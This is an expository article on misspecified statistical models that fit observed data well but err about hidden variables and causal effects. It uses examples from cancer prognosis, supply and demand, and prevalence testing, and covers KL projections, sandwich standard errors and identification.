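# Misspecified models that predict well but are wrong about hidden variables and causes

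## Predicting data and learning what lies behind them

A statistical model is a mathematical description of how data came about. Researchers fit models to what they have measured, but they often want to learn about something they have not, such as an unrecorded quantity or the result of an action nobody has taken yet. A model can match the measurements closely and still be wrong about what was not measured. One common reason is misspecification, which means that no version of the model the researcher allowed for matches the process that produced the data. Another is that the measurements are not enough to answer the question, however well the model matches them.

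*From algorithms to action* (2024), by van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, gives the example of a model that uses tumour growth before treatment to forecast how long patients with stage IV lung cancer will live. An accurate model will forecast shorter survival for patients with faster-growing tumours. A clinician who reads a forecast of short survival may decide against palliative radiotherapy (radiation that eases the disease without curing it), thinking that the patient will not live long enough to benefit. But faster-growing tumours are more sensitive to radiation, so the clinician has withheld the treatment from the people it would have helped most. The forecast was correct for patients whom doctors treated as they always had, but it included no information about the effect of radiotherapy.

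The lung-cancer model is a thought experiment, but the mistake is common. In *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* (2022), Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues reviewed 33 models that predict how COVID-19 patients will fare. The developers of 21 models recommended them for decisions about starting treatment but had not done an analysis suited to that use.

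Forecasts of risk are sometimes useful for choosing whom to help. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, examined five randomised trials (experiments that assign treatment by chance) on subjects including job training and acupuncture for headaches. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited more on average, though risk left much of the variation in benefit unexplained. In other settings the link is weak or missing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses a model that improved forecasts of how long people would stay unemployed, but the forecasts were generally unrelated to who gained from the services on offer. Inoue (2025), in *The High-benefit Approach*, reports a reanalysis of SPRINT, a large trial of intensive blood-pressure control. Treating everyone with a systolic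 pressure of 130 or more lowered cardiovascular risk by 1.65 percentage points on average, compared with 9.36 points from treating everyone whose estimated benefit was above zero. But benefit is harder to estimate than risk, and in most of Sharma and Wilder's trials the recorded features contained too little information to estimate it accurately.

### Observables, latent variables and likelihood

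An *observable* is a variable whose values appear in the data used to fit or test a model. Tumour growth rate and survival time are observables in the lung-cancer example. A *latent variable* is a variable in the model whose values are never in the data, so the researcher has to infer them. Each tumour's sensitivity to radiation would be a latent variable if the model included it but nobody had measured it.

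Fitting a model means choosing among candidate probability distributions. The set of candidates is called the *model class*, and Cui (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, reserves the term "statistical model" for the whole set. In a very simple model class, for example, every patient in a group has the same probability *q* of dying within a year, and each value of *q* from 0 to 1 gives one candidate.

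The *likelihood* of a candidate is the probability it gives to the observed data. Suppose ten patients enter the study and three particular ones die. The candidate *q* = 0.2 gives this record a probability of 0.2³ × 0.8⁷, or about 0.0017. The candidate *q* = 0.3 gives it about 0.0022, the highest value for any *q*. A researcher who fits by maximum likelihood therefore picks 0.3.

A Bayesian researcher considers several candidates and assigns a probability to each. These probabilities are called the *prior* before the researcher sees the data and the *posterior* after conditioning on the data. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. If the only candidates are 0.2 and 0.3 and the prior gives each 50%, the posterior after ten patients is about 43% for 0.2 and 57% for 0.3, which is close to the prior because ten patients don't provide much evidence.

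### Measuring the distance from the truth

With more data the likelihoods of good and bad candidates pull apart, and the standard measure of how fast is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. It is the average log-likelihood lost by using one distribution in place of the true one. Write *p* for the true distribution and *q* for the candidate. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the definition for a variable *x* with separate possible values as

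$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

When there are only two outcomes, such as death and survival, *p* and *q* can stand for the two probabilities of death, and the sum has two terms:

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Suppose the true death rate is 0.3 and the candidate's estimate is 0.2. The first term is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.1216, and the second is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.0935, so the divergence is about 0.028. That is negligible for one patient, but over 1,000 patients the expected loss adds up to about 28. Because these are natural logarithms, a typical record of that length is about e^28 (more than a trillion) times as probable under the true rate as under the candidate. Shlens (2014), in *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory*, derives the formula from this kind of repeated measurement.

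The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the candidate rules out something that happens. Its value can also change when the two distributions are swapped, which is one reason it is not a true distance. It is 0.028 when the true probability is 0.3 and the candidate's is 0.2, but 0.026 when the true probability is 0.2 and the candidate's is 0.3.

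If the true rate is still 0.3 but the researcher allows only 0.2 and 0.5, the model class excludes the truth. As patients accumulate, the posterior approaches certainty that the rate is 0.2, because its divergence from the truth is 0.028, compared with 0.082 for 0.5. Statisticians call the value on which such a fit settles the *pseudo-true value*. A posterior of 99.9% on a candidate therefore means that it did better than the others in the class, though all of them may be false.

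When researchers fit a model to data, the formula for its divergence from the truth includes only observable variables. Two models that give these variables the same distribution therefore have the same divergence, whatever they imply about latent variables or causes.

### Causal effects and counterfactuals

A *causal effect* is the change in an outcome's distribution when someone intervenes to set a variable. The notation do(*x*) marks the intervention, so P(death | do(transplant)) is the probability of death if doctors gave everyone in the population a transplant. P(death | transplant) is the death rate among people who actually received one. The two can differ widely. If surgeons operate only on the sickest patients, recipients may die more often than other patients even if the operation saves lives.

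Hernán and Robins (2020) illustrate the idea in *Causal Inference* with an imaginary family of twenty Greek gods and their relatives. Ten would die if all twenty received a heart transplant, and ten would also die if none did. The probability of death is 0.5 under either intervention, so the transplant has no average causal effect on survival in this family.

A *counterfactual* is what would have happened to a given case had something been different. In an example invented by Hernán and Robins, Zeus received a new heart on 1 January and died five days later, but would have been alive that day without the operation. Five of his relatives would also die with a transplant and live without one. Another six would die without a transplant and live with one, so transplants make no difference to the family's death rate. Hospital records could not show these individual effects directly, because each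 patient either has the operation or does not, and the other outcome never occurs. Hernán and Robins can specify both outcomes for all twenty family members only because the example is invented.

The clinician in the lung-cancer example needed to know a causal effect, namely how much longer patients with fast-growing tumours would live with radiotherapy than without it. The model instead predicted survival from growth rate under the mix of treatments that past doctors had chosen. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call the missing quantity a prediction under intervention. Estimating it requires either randomised treatment or the assumption that the analyst has recorded everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and survival.

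### Structural and reduced-form models

Some models describe the hidden machinery and some leave it out. A *structural model* includes the latent variables and relates them to the observables. A *reduced-form model* gives only the resulting relation among observables, with the latent variables summed out. If *x* is the input, *y* the outcome and *z* the latent variable, the step from one to the other is

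$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z).$$

Suppose tumours come in an aggressive and a mild type that no test can distinguish. In one structural model, 40% of patients have the aggressive type, and 60% of them die within a year, compared with 10% of the others. The overall death rate is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. In a rival model, only 20% have the aggressive type, and the death rates are 70% and 20%. The overall rate is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 0.30. No amount of data on these deaths alone can distinguish the two models. They are *observationally equivalent*, which means that they give the observables the same distribution but may differ on everything else.

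The two models do differ on what a drug would achieve if it turned every aggressive tumour into a mild one. Under the first model it would cut the death rate from 30% to 10%, and under the second from 30% to 20%. If the first model is true, the second is a case of *structural misspecification*, in which the hidden or causal part of a model is false even though the model may reproduce the observables exactly. A reduced-form model avoids this error by making no claim about tumour types, but for the same reason it gives no estimate of the drug's effect. Economists call a quantity *identified* when the distribution of the observables and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely, and the drug's effect is not identified here.

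The vocabulary comes from economics, where it is used inconsistently. In the lecture slides *Structural vs. Reduced Form*, Haile (2021) complains that most applied economists now use "reduced form" wrongly or incoherently. In the textbook sense, an economist obtains a reduced form by solving a structural model, so that each outcome the model determines depends only on outside inputs and unobserved shocks. Averaging over those shocks gives the kind of summed-out model in the formula above.

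Haile's standard example is supply and demand, and made-up numbers show the difference. Let buyers want a quantity *Q* = 100 − *P* + *u* at price *P*, and let sellers ask a price *P* = *c* + *Q* + *v*, where *c* is the cost of materials and *u* and *v* are unobserved shocks. Solving the two equations together gives

$$P=\frac{100+c+u+v}{2},\qquad Q=\frac{100-c+u-v}{2}.$$

With *c* at 20 and no shocks, the price is 60 and the quantity 40. An economist can learn the solved equations from past prices, quantities and costs without separating buyers from sellers, provided costs vary independently of the shocks. These equations correctly predict that a rise of 10 in the cost of materials will raise the price by 5. They can't predict the effect of a law that caps the price at 50, because prices would no longer be set as they were in the past. The structural equations can be used to work out that,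 under the cap, sellers would offer 30 units while buyers would want 50. As Haile notes, a reduced form can answer those what-if questions in which the change leaves the mapping from inputs to outcomes intact. Structural estimation is meant to recover features that stay the same when policy changes, but it is an assumption that the chosen features do.

### Good predictive fit, and how this error differs from overfitting

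A model has *good predictive fit* when it achieves a high average log-likelihood or a low error, such as a small squared error, on held-out data, meaning records from the same source that the researcher kept out of the fitting. This is a sound test for forecasting as long as new cases also come from that source. In medicine, a stricter version called prospective validation tests the model on new patients under a protocol fixed in advance, but the lung-cancer model passes if their doctors treat them as before. It can even pass after doctors start to act on its forecasts. They give less radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, those patients die sooner, and the forecasts of poor survival come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) analyses this problem formally and shows in simulations that it can occur without extreme treatment effects.

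These errors differ from overfitting, which happens when a model is too flexible for the amount of data and fits chance features of the sample. In a variant of Hernán and Robins's example, 57% of a huge population would die without treatment, but 50% of a sample of twenty would. That gap is within the typical error for twenty people, which is about 11 percentage points. With 2,000 people, the typical error is about 1 point. Overfitting also shrinks as data accumulate, and a researcher can usually detect it before then, because an overfitted model does well on the data used to fit it and badly on held-out data.

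Errors from misspecification need not shrink with more data. Steinhardt's 2017 essay *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* illustrates this with a straight line fitted to data from a curve. Suppose the truth is *y* = *x*² and the data are spread evenly over values of *x* from 0 to 1. The best-fitting line is *y* = *x* − 1/6. Its typical error over that range is about 0.07, so if the measurements are at all noisy, it will look fine on held-out data. At *x* = 3, however, the line gives 2.83 and the truth is 9. A million more points between 0 and 1 would only estimate the same line more precisely. If the data had covered 2 to 3 instead, the best line would have had a slope of 5 instead of 1, so the "effect of *x*" that a researcher reports depends on the range of the data.

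The straight line is an example of *statistical misspecification*, meaning that no member of the model class reproduces the true distribution of the observables. In principle, enough precise data would reveal the curvature, and a researcher could remove the error by adding a squared term. The two tumour models, by contrast, both reproduce the death rate exactly, so neither more records of the same kind nor a more flexible way of forecasting deaths can separate them. Telling them apart would take a different kind of observation, such as a test that distinguishes the two tumour types or a trial of the drug. Van Amsterdam and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the lung-cancer model, whose value for treatment decisions does not follow from its accuracy at any sample size.

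## What a fitted model converges to when every candidate is false

When the model class excludes the truth, the estimate usually still converges to the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution of the observables, as in the earlier example of two false death rates.

To see why, write *p* for the true distribution and *q*_θ for the candidate with parameter value θ, which might be a death rate or the slope of a line. Splitting the logarithm in the definition of the divergence gives

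$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta)=\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)-\sum_x p(x)\ln q_\theta(x).$$

The first sum does not involve θ, so it is the same for every candidate. The second is the expected log-likelihood, the average of ln *q*_θ(*x*) over records from the true process. The divergence is therefore smallest where the expected log-likelihood is largest. A researcher cannot compute that expectation without knowing *p*, but can average ln *q*_θ over *n* actual records. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches the expectation as *n* grows, and under mild conditions the θ that maximises the average approaches the θ that maximises the expectation.

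Statisticians call the distribution at that limit the *KL projection* of the truth onto the model class, and its parameter value the pseudo-true value. Harel and Routtenberg (2023), in *Non-Bayesian Post-Model-Selection Estimation as Estimation Under Model Misspecification*, measure an estimator's error from the pseudo-true value because the parameters of an assumed model need not appear in the true one, and so may have no true values. When a line is fitted to a curve, for instance, there is no single true slope.

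The researcher does not know the first sum in the formula either, so likelihoods can show which of two candidates is closer to the truth, and by how much, but not how far the better one is from it.

Economists usually cite White (1982), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, for a unified treatment of this result. White credited Huber (1967) and Berk (1966) with independently raising the question of convergence. Huber found general conditions under which maximum-likelihood estimates converge even when the model is false. Berk studied Bayesian posteriors in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the Bayesian result to models too flexible to describe with a finite list of parameters, showing that the posterior still gathers near the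 candidates with the smallest divergence.

Berk also showed that several candidates can tie, in which case the posterior may never settle. In an example adapted from *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2025), a coin is fair, but the only candidates for its probability of heads are 1/4 and 3/4. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 100 tosses the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about ten, so the posterior odds are around 59,000 to 1 for one of two equally false candidates. With more tosses, the favoured candidate keeps changing. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes Estimates Under Possibly Incorrect Models* (Bunke and Milhaud, 1998) constructs a similar case with normal distributions, in which the posterior mean never stops moving across the whole interval between two pseudo-true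 values, including values that fit worse than either.

### The part of the error that fitting ignores

Now suppose the model includes a latent variable *z* as well as the observables *x*. Let *P* be the true distribution and *Q* the model's. The probability of any pair factors as *P*(*x*, *z*) = *P*(*x*) *P*(*z* | *x*), and likewise for *Q*, so the logarithm of the ratio between them splits into two pieces. Averaging both pieces over the true distribution gives

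$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x,z)\,\|\,Q(x,z)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x)\,\|\,Q(x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{P(x)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(z\mid x)\,\|\,Q(z\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The left side is the model's total error. On the right, the observable term measures the error about *x*, and the hidden term measures the average error about *z* once *x* is known. The data contain only *x*, so the likelihood depends only on *Q*(*x*), and fitting minimizes only the observable term.

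Suppose the first tumour model from the previous section, in which 40% of patients have the aggressive type, is true, and call the second, in which only 20% do, the rival. Both give the same overall death rate, so the rival's observable term is zero. Its hidden term is 0.136. Among patients who die, 80% have aggressive tumours under the true model, compared with 47% under the rival. The hidden term has no upper limit, because a model can keep the death rate at 30% while making the share of aggressive tumours among the dead arbitrarily close to zero. Once that share is small, each tenfold cut adds about 0.55 to the hidden term and nothing to the observable term.

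Fitting can even select the worse model. A model that is correct except for putting the death rate for mild tumours at 12% instead of 10% implies an overall death rate of 31.2%, so its observable term is about 0.0003. Its total error is only about 0.0012, roughly a hundredth of the rival's. For patients given the drug that turns aggressive tumours into mild ones, it predicts a death rate of 12%, close to the true 10%, while the rival predicts 20%. But the rival fits the death records better, so if those are the only data, a posterior that started at even odds would almost certainly favour the rival by more than a million to one after 100,000 patients.

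### What a small observable term guarantees

A close fit to the observables does guarantee something. Let *A* be any event that the observables settle, such as "the patient dies within a year". Pinsker's inequality limits the model's error about its probability:

$$|P(A)-Q(A)|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x)\,\|\,Q(x)\big)}.$$

The proof starts from the identity above, with the occurrence of *A* in the role of *x* and the rest of the record in the role of *z*. Because the term for the rest of the record cannot be negative, the divergence for the whole record is at least as large as the divergence for the yes-or-no question of whether *A* happens. Now write *a* for *P*(*A*) and *b* for *Q*(*A*), and consider

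$$f(b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}-2(a-b)^2.$$

The derivative of *f* with respect to *b* is (*b* − *a*)(1/[*b*(1 − *b*)] − 4). Since *b*(1 − *b*) is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative. So *f* is non-increasing for *b* below *a* and non-decreasing for *b* above *a*, and its minimum is *f*(*a*) = 0. The divergence is therefore at least 2(*a* − *b*)², which rearranges to the inequality.

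When the candidate death rate is 0.2 and the true rate is 0.3, the divergence is 0.028 and the bound is about 0.12. The actual error is 0.10, so the bound is fairly tight here.

The guarantee is weaker for small groups. An overall divergence of 0.0002 keeps every observable probability within one percentage point. But if all of the divergence comes from a group that makes up 1% of patients, the divergence inside that group is 0.02, which allows an error of up to ten percentage points in its death rate. The guarantee also applies only to observable quantities in records from the source that produced the data, so it does not cover the tumour type, which is not observed, or the death rate under a new drug, which belongs to a different distribution.

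### A straight line fitted to a curve

The slope of a line fitted to *y* = *x*² depends, as the previous section noted, on the range of the data. That slope is a pseudo-true value, and a short calculation gives it exactly. Let *Y* equal *X*² plus noise too slight to affect the figures below, and suppose an analyst fits a line by least squares. This is maximum likelihood for a model in which *Y* is a straight line plus normal noise of constant spread, because the log-likelihood of such noise falls in proportion to the squared error. The pseudo-true slope is therefore the one with the smallest expected squared error, which is

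$$\beta^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

If *X* is uniform between 0 and 1, the covariance of *X* and *X*² is 1/4 − 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12. The variance of *X* is also 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line accounts for 94% of the variance of *Y* (an R² of 0.94). If *X* is uniform between 1 and 2, the covariance is 1/4, the slope is 3, and R² is 0.99. Both lines fit well, though one slope is three times the other. The typical error is 0.075 on both ranges, and R² is higher on the second only because *Y* varies more there.

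*Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) points out that the best-fitting line does not depend on the distribution of the inputs when the true relation is a straight line. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends this idea to any kind of regression, defining a regression as misspecified if the quantity it estimates changes with the distribution of the inputs. An analyst can look for this by refitting the model on different parts of the data.

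### Standard errors around the pseudo-true value

A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. The textbook formula assumes that the model is true. White and Huber's alternative, the *sandwich estimator*, does not. For the slope of a line fitted to *n* points it is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}^2\approx\frac1n\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\mu)^2r^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(X)^2},$$

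where μ is the mean of *X* and *r* is a point's distance above or below the best line. The name comes from the version for several inputs, in which the same matrix stands on both sides of another. The textbook formula replaces the numerator with Var(*X*) times the average of *r*², which is correct only if the size of the misses is unrelated to (*X* − μ)².

In the curve example the misses are largest at the two ends of the range, where (*X* − μ)² is also largest. With 100 points between 0 and 1, the textbook standard error is 0.026 and the sandwich version is 0.032. Differences in the sampled values of *X*, rather than noise, cause almost all of this variation, because each sample produces a slightly different line. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) describe this effect in detail in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, and compare the two formulas on data about homelessness in 505 census tracts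 in Los Angeles. For the percentage of industrial use in a tract, the sandwich standard error was 84% larger than the textbook one. The ratio of the estimate to its standard error therefore fell from 2.8, which researchers usually count as good evidence of an association, to 1.5, which they do not. For median income, the sandwich standard error was 42% smaller.

But a correct standard error around the pseudo-true value doesn't help a researcher who wanted a different quantity. With 10,000 points between 0 and 1, the sandwich formula gives a 95% interval for the slope of about 0.994 to 1.006. Yet if *X* causes *Y*, raising *X* from 1 to 2 would increase *Y* by 3, which is far outside that interval. White said explicitly that the estimator's limit may or may not be the parameter of interest, and Reid (2024), in lecture slides, describes using robust standard errors as changing the goal of inference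 and then carrying on more or less as usual.

David Freedman was harsher in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (in Collier, Sekhon and Stark, 2009). He argued that if a model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are nearly correct too. If it is badly wrong, the sandwich estimator may correct the variance estimate, but the parameters probably mean little except as descriptions of the data. In *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, King and Roberts (2015) treat a large gap between the usual and robust standard errors as a sign that something else in the analysis is biased. Agreement between them is weaker evidence that the model is correct because, as Buja and colleagues note, some misspecifications leave the textbook formula valid. The comparison also uses only observed variables, so it cannot detect an error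 confined to the hidden term.

### How a tiny change in the truth can move the projection

The pseudo-true value can also be unstable. Park and colleagues give an example in which nearly all observations come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while a small fraction ε comes from a narrow band around a distant value *a*. The analyst fits a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown centre. The KL projection is centred at the overall mean, ε*a*. If one observation in 1,000 comes from a band around 10,000, the contamination changes the probability of any event by at most 0.001, but it moves the pseudo-true centre from 0 to 10, and almost no observations lie near 10.

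The centre moves so far because the normal log-likelihood falls with the square of an observation's distance from the centre, without limit. Moving the centre from 0 to 10 lowers the log-likelihood by an average of 50 for each ordinary observation but raises it by about 100,000 for each distant one. Since one observation in 1,000 is distant, the gain averages about 100 per observation, twice the loss.

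A modest sample might not reveal this. About 90% of samples of 100 would contain no distant value, and their estimates would fall near 0, far from the value to which the fit eventually converges. Park and colleagues prefer to estimate a projection based on a different measure of distance, such as the Hellinger distance. That projection stays near 0 when the contamination is slight.

This kind of jump can happen without outliers. In the coin example, the pseudo-true value is 1/4 if the true probability of heads is 0.499, and 3/4 if it is 0.501.

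### When the best approximation is enough

Defenders of the pseudo-true value reply that no model is exactly true. Buja and colleagues quote the statistician David Cox, who wrote that "the very word model implies simplification and idealization." On their view, a fitted slope is a summary that any joint distribution of *X* and *Y* has, just as any distribution of incomes has a mean. The slope is a weighted average of the slopes of the lines joining every pair of observations, with more weight on pairs that are far apart in *X*. In the example with *X* between 0 and 1, the fitted slope of 1 also happens to equal the average steepness of the curve over that range. If *X* causes *Y*, it correctly gives how much *Y* would rise on average, per unit of *X*, if everyone's *X* rose slightly.

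This defence is sound for describing a population. It also works for forecasting when new cases come from the same source, because the KL projection is then the best forecaster in the class on log-likelihood. Held-out data will show whether it is good enough.

Sometimes the pseudo-true value is the quantity the researcher wanted. Bunke and Milhaud show that for a large family of standard models, fitting recovers the true mean even if the rest of the distribution is wrong. Suppose a hospital's weekly infection counts follow the negative binomial distribution that Park and colleagues use in one of their examples, with a mean of 4 and a variance of 18. An analyst fits a Poisson distribution, which forces the variance to equal the mean. The fit converges to a mean of 4, so it gives the correct expected number of infections over a year. But it puts the chance of a week without infections at 1.8%,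 when the true chance is about 18%.

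## False assumptions and missing information as separate sources of error

Suppose a health agency tests a random sample of a city's residents for signs of a past infection, and 10% test positive. The agency wants to know the *prevalence*, the share of residents who have had the infection. Infection is latent, so the agency has to infer it from the test results, and the test produces both false positives and false negatives. Its *sensitivity* is the share of infected people who test positive, and its *specificity* is the share of uninfected people who test negative.

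Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, write the positive rate as the sum of true and false positives. With φ for the positive rate, π for prevalence, δ for sensitivity and γ for specificity,

$$\phi=\pi\delta+(1-\pi)(1-\gamma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{\phi+\gamma-1}{\delta+\gamma-1}.$$

The agency knows only φ, so an analyst has to assume values for sensitivity and specificity before solving for prevalence. Different assumptions give very different answers:

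| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Implied prevalence | Standard error with 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.30 points |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 6.7% | 0.40 points |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0% | 0.43 points |

Every row reproduces the 10% positive rate exactly. In the last row, nobody has had the infection and all the positives are false. The positive rate has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, which the analyst divides by δ + γ − 1 to get the standard error of the prevalence. A million tests would make the standard errors ten times smaller but leave the three estimates just as far apart. For the rest of this example, suppose the middle row is the truth.

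### When the data fix an answer

In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, Koopmans (1949) divided inference into two steps. A researcher first infers the distribution of the observables from the observations, and then infers the underlying structure from that distribution. More tests help the agency only with the first step.

Koopmans and Reiersøl (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, gave a general definition of identification. They defined a structure as one distribution of the latent variables together with the relations that link them to the observables, and a model as a set of such structures. Each structure generates exactly one distribution of the observables, but different structures can generate the same one, in which case they are observationally equivalent. A quantity is identified if it has the same value in every structure in the model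 that is observationally equivalent to the true one. They concluded of the distribution of the observables that "anything not implied in this distribution is not a possible object of statistical inference."

The three rows of the table are equivalent structures. Economists and causation researchers have found equivalent pairs where the choice between structures matters much more, such as Sargent's macroeconomic theories, which fit the same history but have different policy implications, and causal models whose arrows point in opposite directions.

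Prevalence is identified if the analyst assumes exact values for sensitivity and specificity. If the analyst assumes only that sensitivity is at least 0.8 and specificity at least 0.9, prevalence could be anything from 0 to 12.5%. Economists call such a quantity *partially identified* and the range its *identified set*.

Identification can also rest on an assumption that looks like a technical detail. Koopmans and Reiersøl consider a straight-line relation between two quantities, both measured with normally distributed error. The measurements are compatible with any slope if the quantities are also normal, but otherwise they determine the slope, because any skewness must come from the quantities. If the errors are skewed, an analyst who relies on this argument can get the slope wrong.

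### A true model with an open answer, and a false one with a precise answer

The analyst who allows a range of accuracies has a true model, since the real sensitivity and specificity lie inside the ranges. This analyst's answer, 0 to 12.5%, is correct but imprecise. Testing more people will not narrow it, but readers can see from its width that information is missing.

An analyst who assumes a perfect test estimates prevalence at 10%, with a 95% interval from 9.4% to 10.6%. The true prevalence of 6.7% is 11 standard errors below that estimate. With a million tests, the interval would run from 9.94% to 10.06%, and the true value would be 111 standard errors away. This is the most deceptive of the possible errors because prevalence is identified only under the false assumption. Without that assumption, the estimate would have no single value to converge to. With it, the standard error still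 shrinks as the sample grows, which makes the wrong answer look well established.

False assumptions can also narrow a range without reducing it to a point. Suppose a laboratory in a second city finds 19% positive, and each laboratory's accuracy may lie anywhere in the ranges above. Prevalence in the second city is then between 10% and 23.75%. An analyst who assumes that the two cities have the same prevalence will keep only the overlap, 10% to 12.5%. If both tests have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, the true prevalence is 6.7% in the first city and 18.7% in the second, so the narrow range is wrong for both, though it is compatible with all the results. If the second city had found 23% positive, the two ranges would not have overlapped, and the analyst would have discovered the mistake.

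Kaido and Molinari (2024), in *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification*, warn that misspecification can leave the set of compatible values empty or spuriously tight, and that researchers may take the tightness as a sign of highly informative data. They cite work by Andrews and Kwon showing that statistical tests often fail to detect this misspecification.

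Researchers are also tempted to choose models that give precise answers, since these are easier to publish than ranges. Koopmans and Reiersøl wrote that scientific honesty requires researchers to choose a model from prior knowledge, and perhaps for simplicity, but not because it identifies the quantity they care about. Half a century later, in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, Gustafson (2005) still described simplifying a nonidentified model as the conventional wisdom, and questioned whether changing a model to make it identifiable is always a good idea.

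### An exact fit with a false structure

The perfect-test model is structurally misspecified because its account of the hidden infections is false. It isn't statistically misspecified if the agency has observed only the 10% positive rate, which the model can produce. But suppose the agency tests everyone twice, and the errors in the two tests are independent. About 4.5% of people will test positive both times, and 11% will get one positive and one negative result. A perfect test would give each person the same result both times, so the model is now statistically misspecified too, and the analyst has to reject it.

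The analyst might instead make a weaker assumption, that the test misses some infections but never gives a false positive. If π is the prevalence and δ is the sensitivity, the share of people positive on any one test is then πδ = 0.10, and the share positive on both is πδ² = 0.045. Solving these gives a sensitivity of 0.45 and a prevalence of 22%, with a standard error of about 0.7 points for 10,000 people. The model reproduces every frequency in the data exactly, but its prevalence estimate is off by more than 15 points, compared with about 3 for the analyst who had less data and made a stronger assumption.

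Koopmans and Reiersøl explain why the model's fit doesn't show that its assumptions are true. In the linear economic systems they studied, the data can conflict with the restrictions on an equation only if there are more restrictions than are needed to identify it. Here the analyst has two unknowns and only two independent frequencies, so no frequency is left to check the assumptions. A third test on each person would expose the mistake, because the model implies that 2.0% of people will test positive all three times and the true figure is 3.4%. But an analyst who then estimated sensitivity, specificity and prevalence from the three tests would again have as many unknowns as independent frequencies, and would be relying on the assumption that the errors are independent. That could easily be false, for instance if antibodies to a related virus made the same people test positive every time.

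In accident research, for example, counts of accidents per worker often follow a negative binomial distribution, which arises if each worker has a constant accident rate and the rates differ between workers in a particular way. According to the encyclopedia article *Statistical Identifiability*, the idea of "accident proneness" came from the false belief that the distribution could arise only under these conditions.

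A contagious process, in which each accident makes a worker more likely to have another, can produce the same annual counts as a mixture of workers with different, fixed accident rates. Suppose every worker starts the year with a rate of 0.69 accidents a year, and each accident raises that worker's rate by another 0.69. Half the workers will have no accidents, a quarter will have one, an eighth two, and so on. A mixture gives exactly these proportions if the workers' rates are exponentially distributed with an average of 1. Annual totals therefore cannot show which model is true, even though the models differ on the effect of an intervention. If a rest after each accident returned workers to their earlier rate, it would cut the average number of accidents from 1 to 0.69 in the contagious case and do nothing in the mixture. The dates of the accidents could distinguish the two models, because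 the contagious process implies that accidents become more frequent during the year.

Some researchers avoid the problem by making no claims about the hidden part of their model. Han, Perez-Tamayo and colleagues (2026), in *Rectified Fisher-Bingham Model for Compositional Data with Zeros*, use latent variables to model the mix of microbes in samples. They state that different latent parameters may produce the same distribution of observations, and they interpret their results only as a description of that distribution.

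### What a Bayesian posterior does

A Bayesian can analyse a model that is not identified by putting a prior on everything unknown. The statistician Dennis Lindley wrote in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach", which San Martín and González (2010) cite as an example of the confusion about the subject. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agreed that the analysis is always possible with a proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to 1), but pointed out that for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior.

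To see where this comes from, let φ be the identified part of the model, here the positive rate, and let ψ be everything else that matters, here the accuracy of the test. The likelihood *L* depends only on φ, so

$$\Pr(\phi,\psi\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;L(\phi)\,\Pr(\phi)\,\Pr(\psi\mid\phi).$$

As data accumulate, the likelihood concentrates the posterior for φ on the actual positive rate. The last factor doesn't depend on the data, so the Bayesian's beliefs about accuracy given the positive rate are the same after a million tests as before the first one.

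The posterior for accuracy alone can still differ from its prior. If the agency had thought any specificity from 0.80 to 1 possible, a positive rate of 10% would rule out only values below 0.90, since false positives alone would then exceed 10%. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) derives the general result that the data determine the identified region and the prior determines the probabilities within it.

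Suppose two Bayesians both know that the sensitivity is 0.8 and start with a uniform prior on prevalence, but have different priors on specificity. Their posteriors for prevalence will differ however many people the agency tests. The first Bayesian considers all specificities from 0.90 to 1 equally likely and, with unlimited data, gets a posterior median of 6.5% and a 95% interval from 0.3% to 12.2%. This median is close to the true prevalence of 6.7% only because the prior happened to be centred on the true specificity. The second thinks high specificities more likely, with a prior density that rises linearly from zero at 0.90. With the same unlimited data, the second gets a median of 9.1% and an interval from 2.1% to 12.4%.

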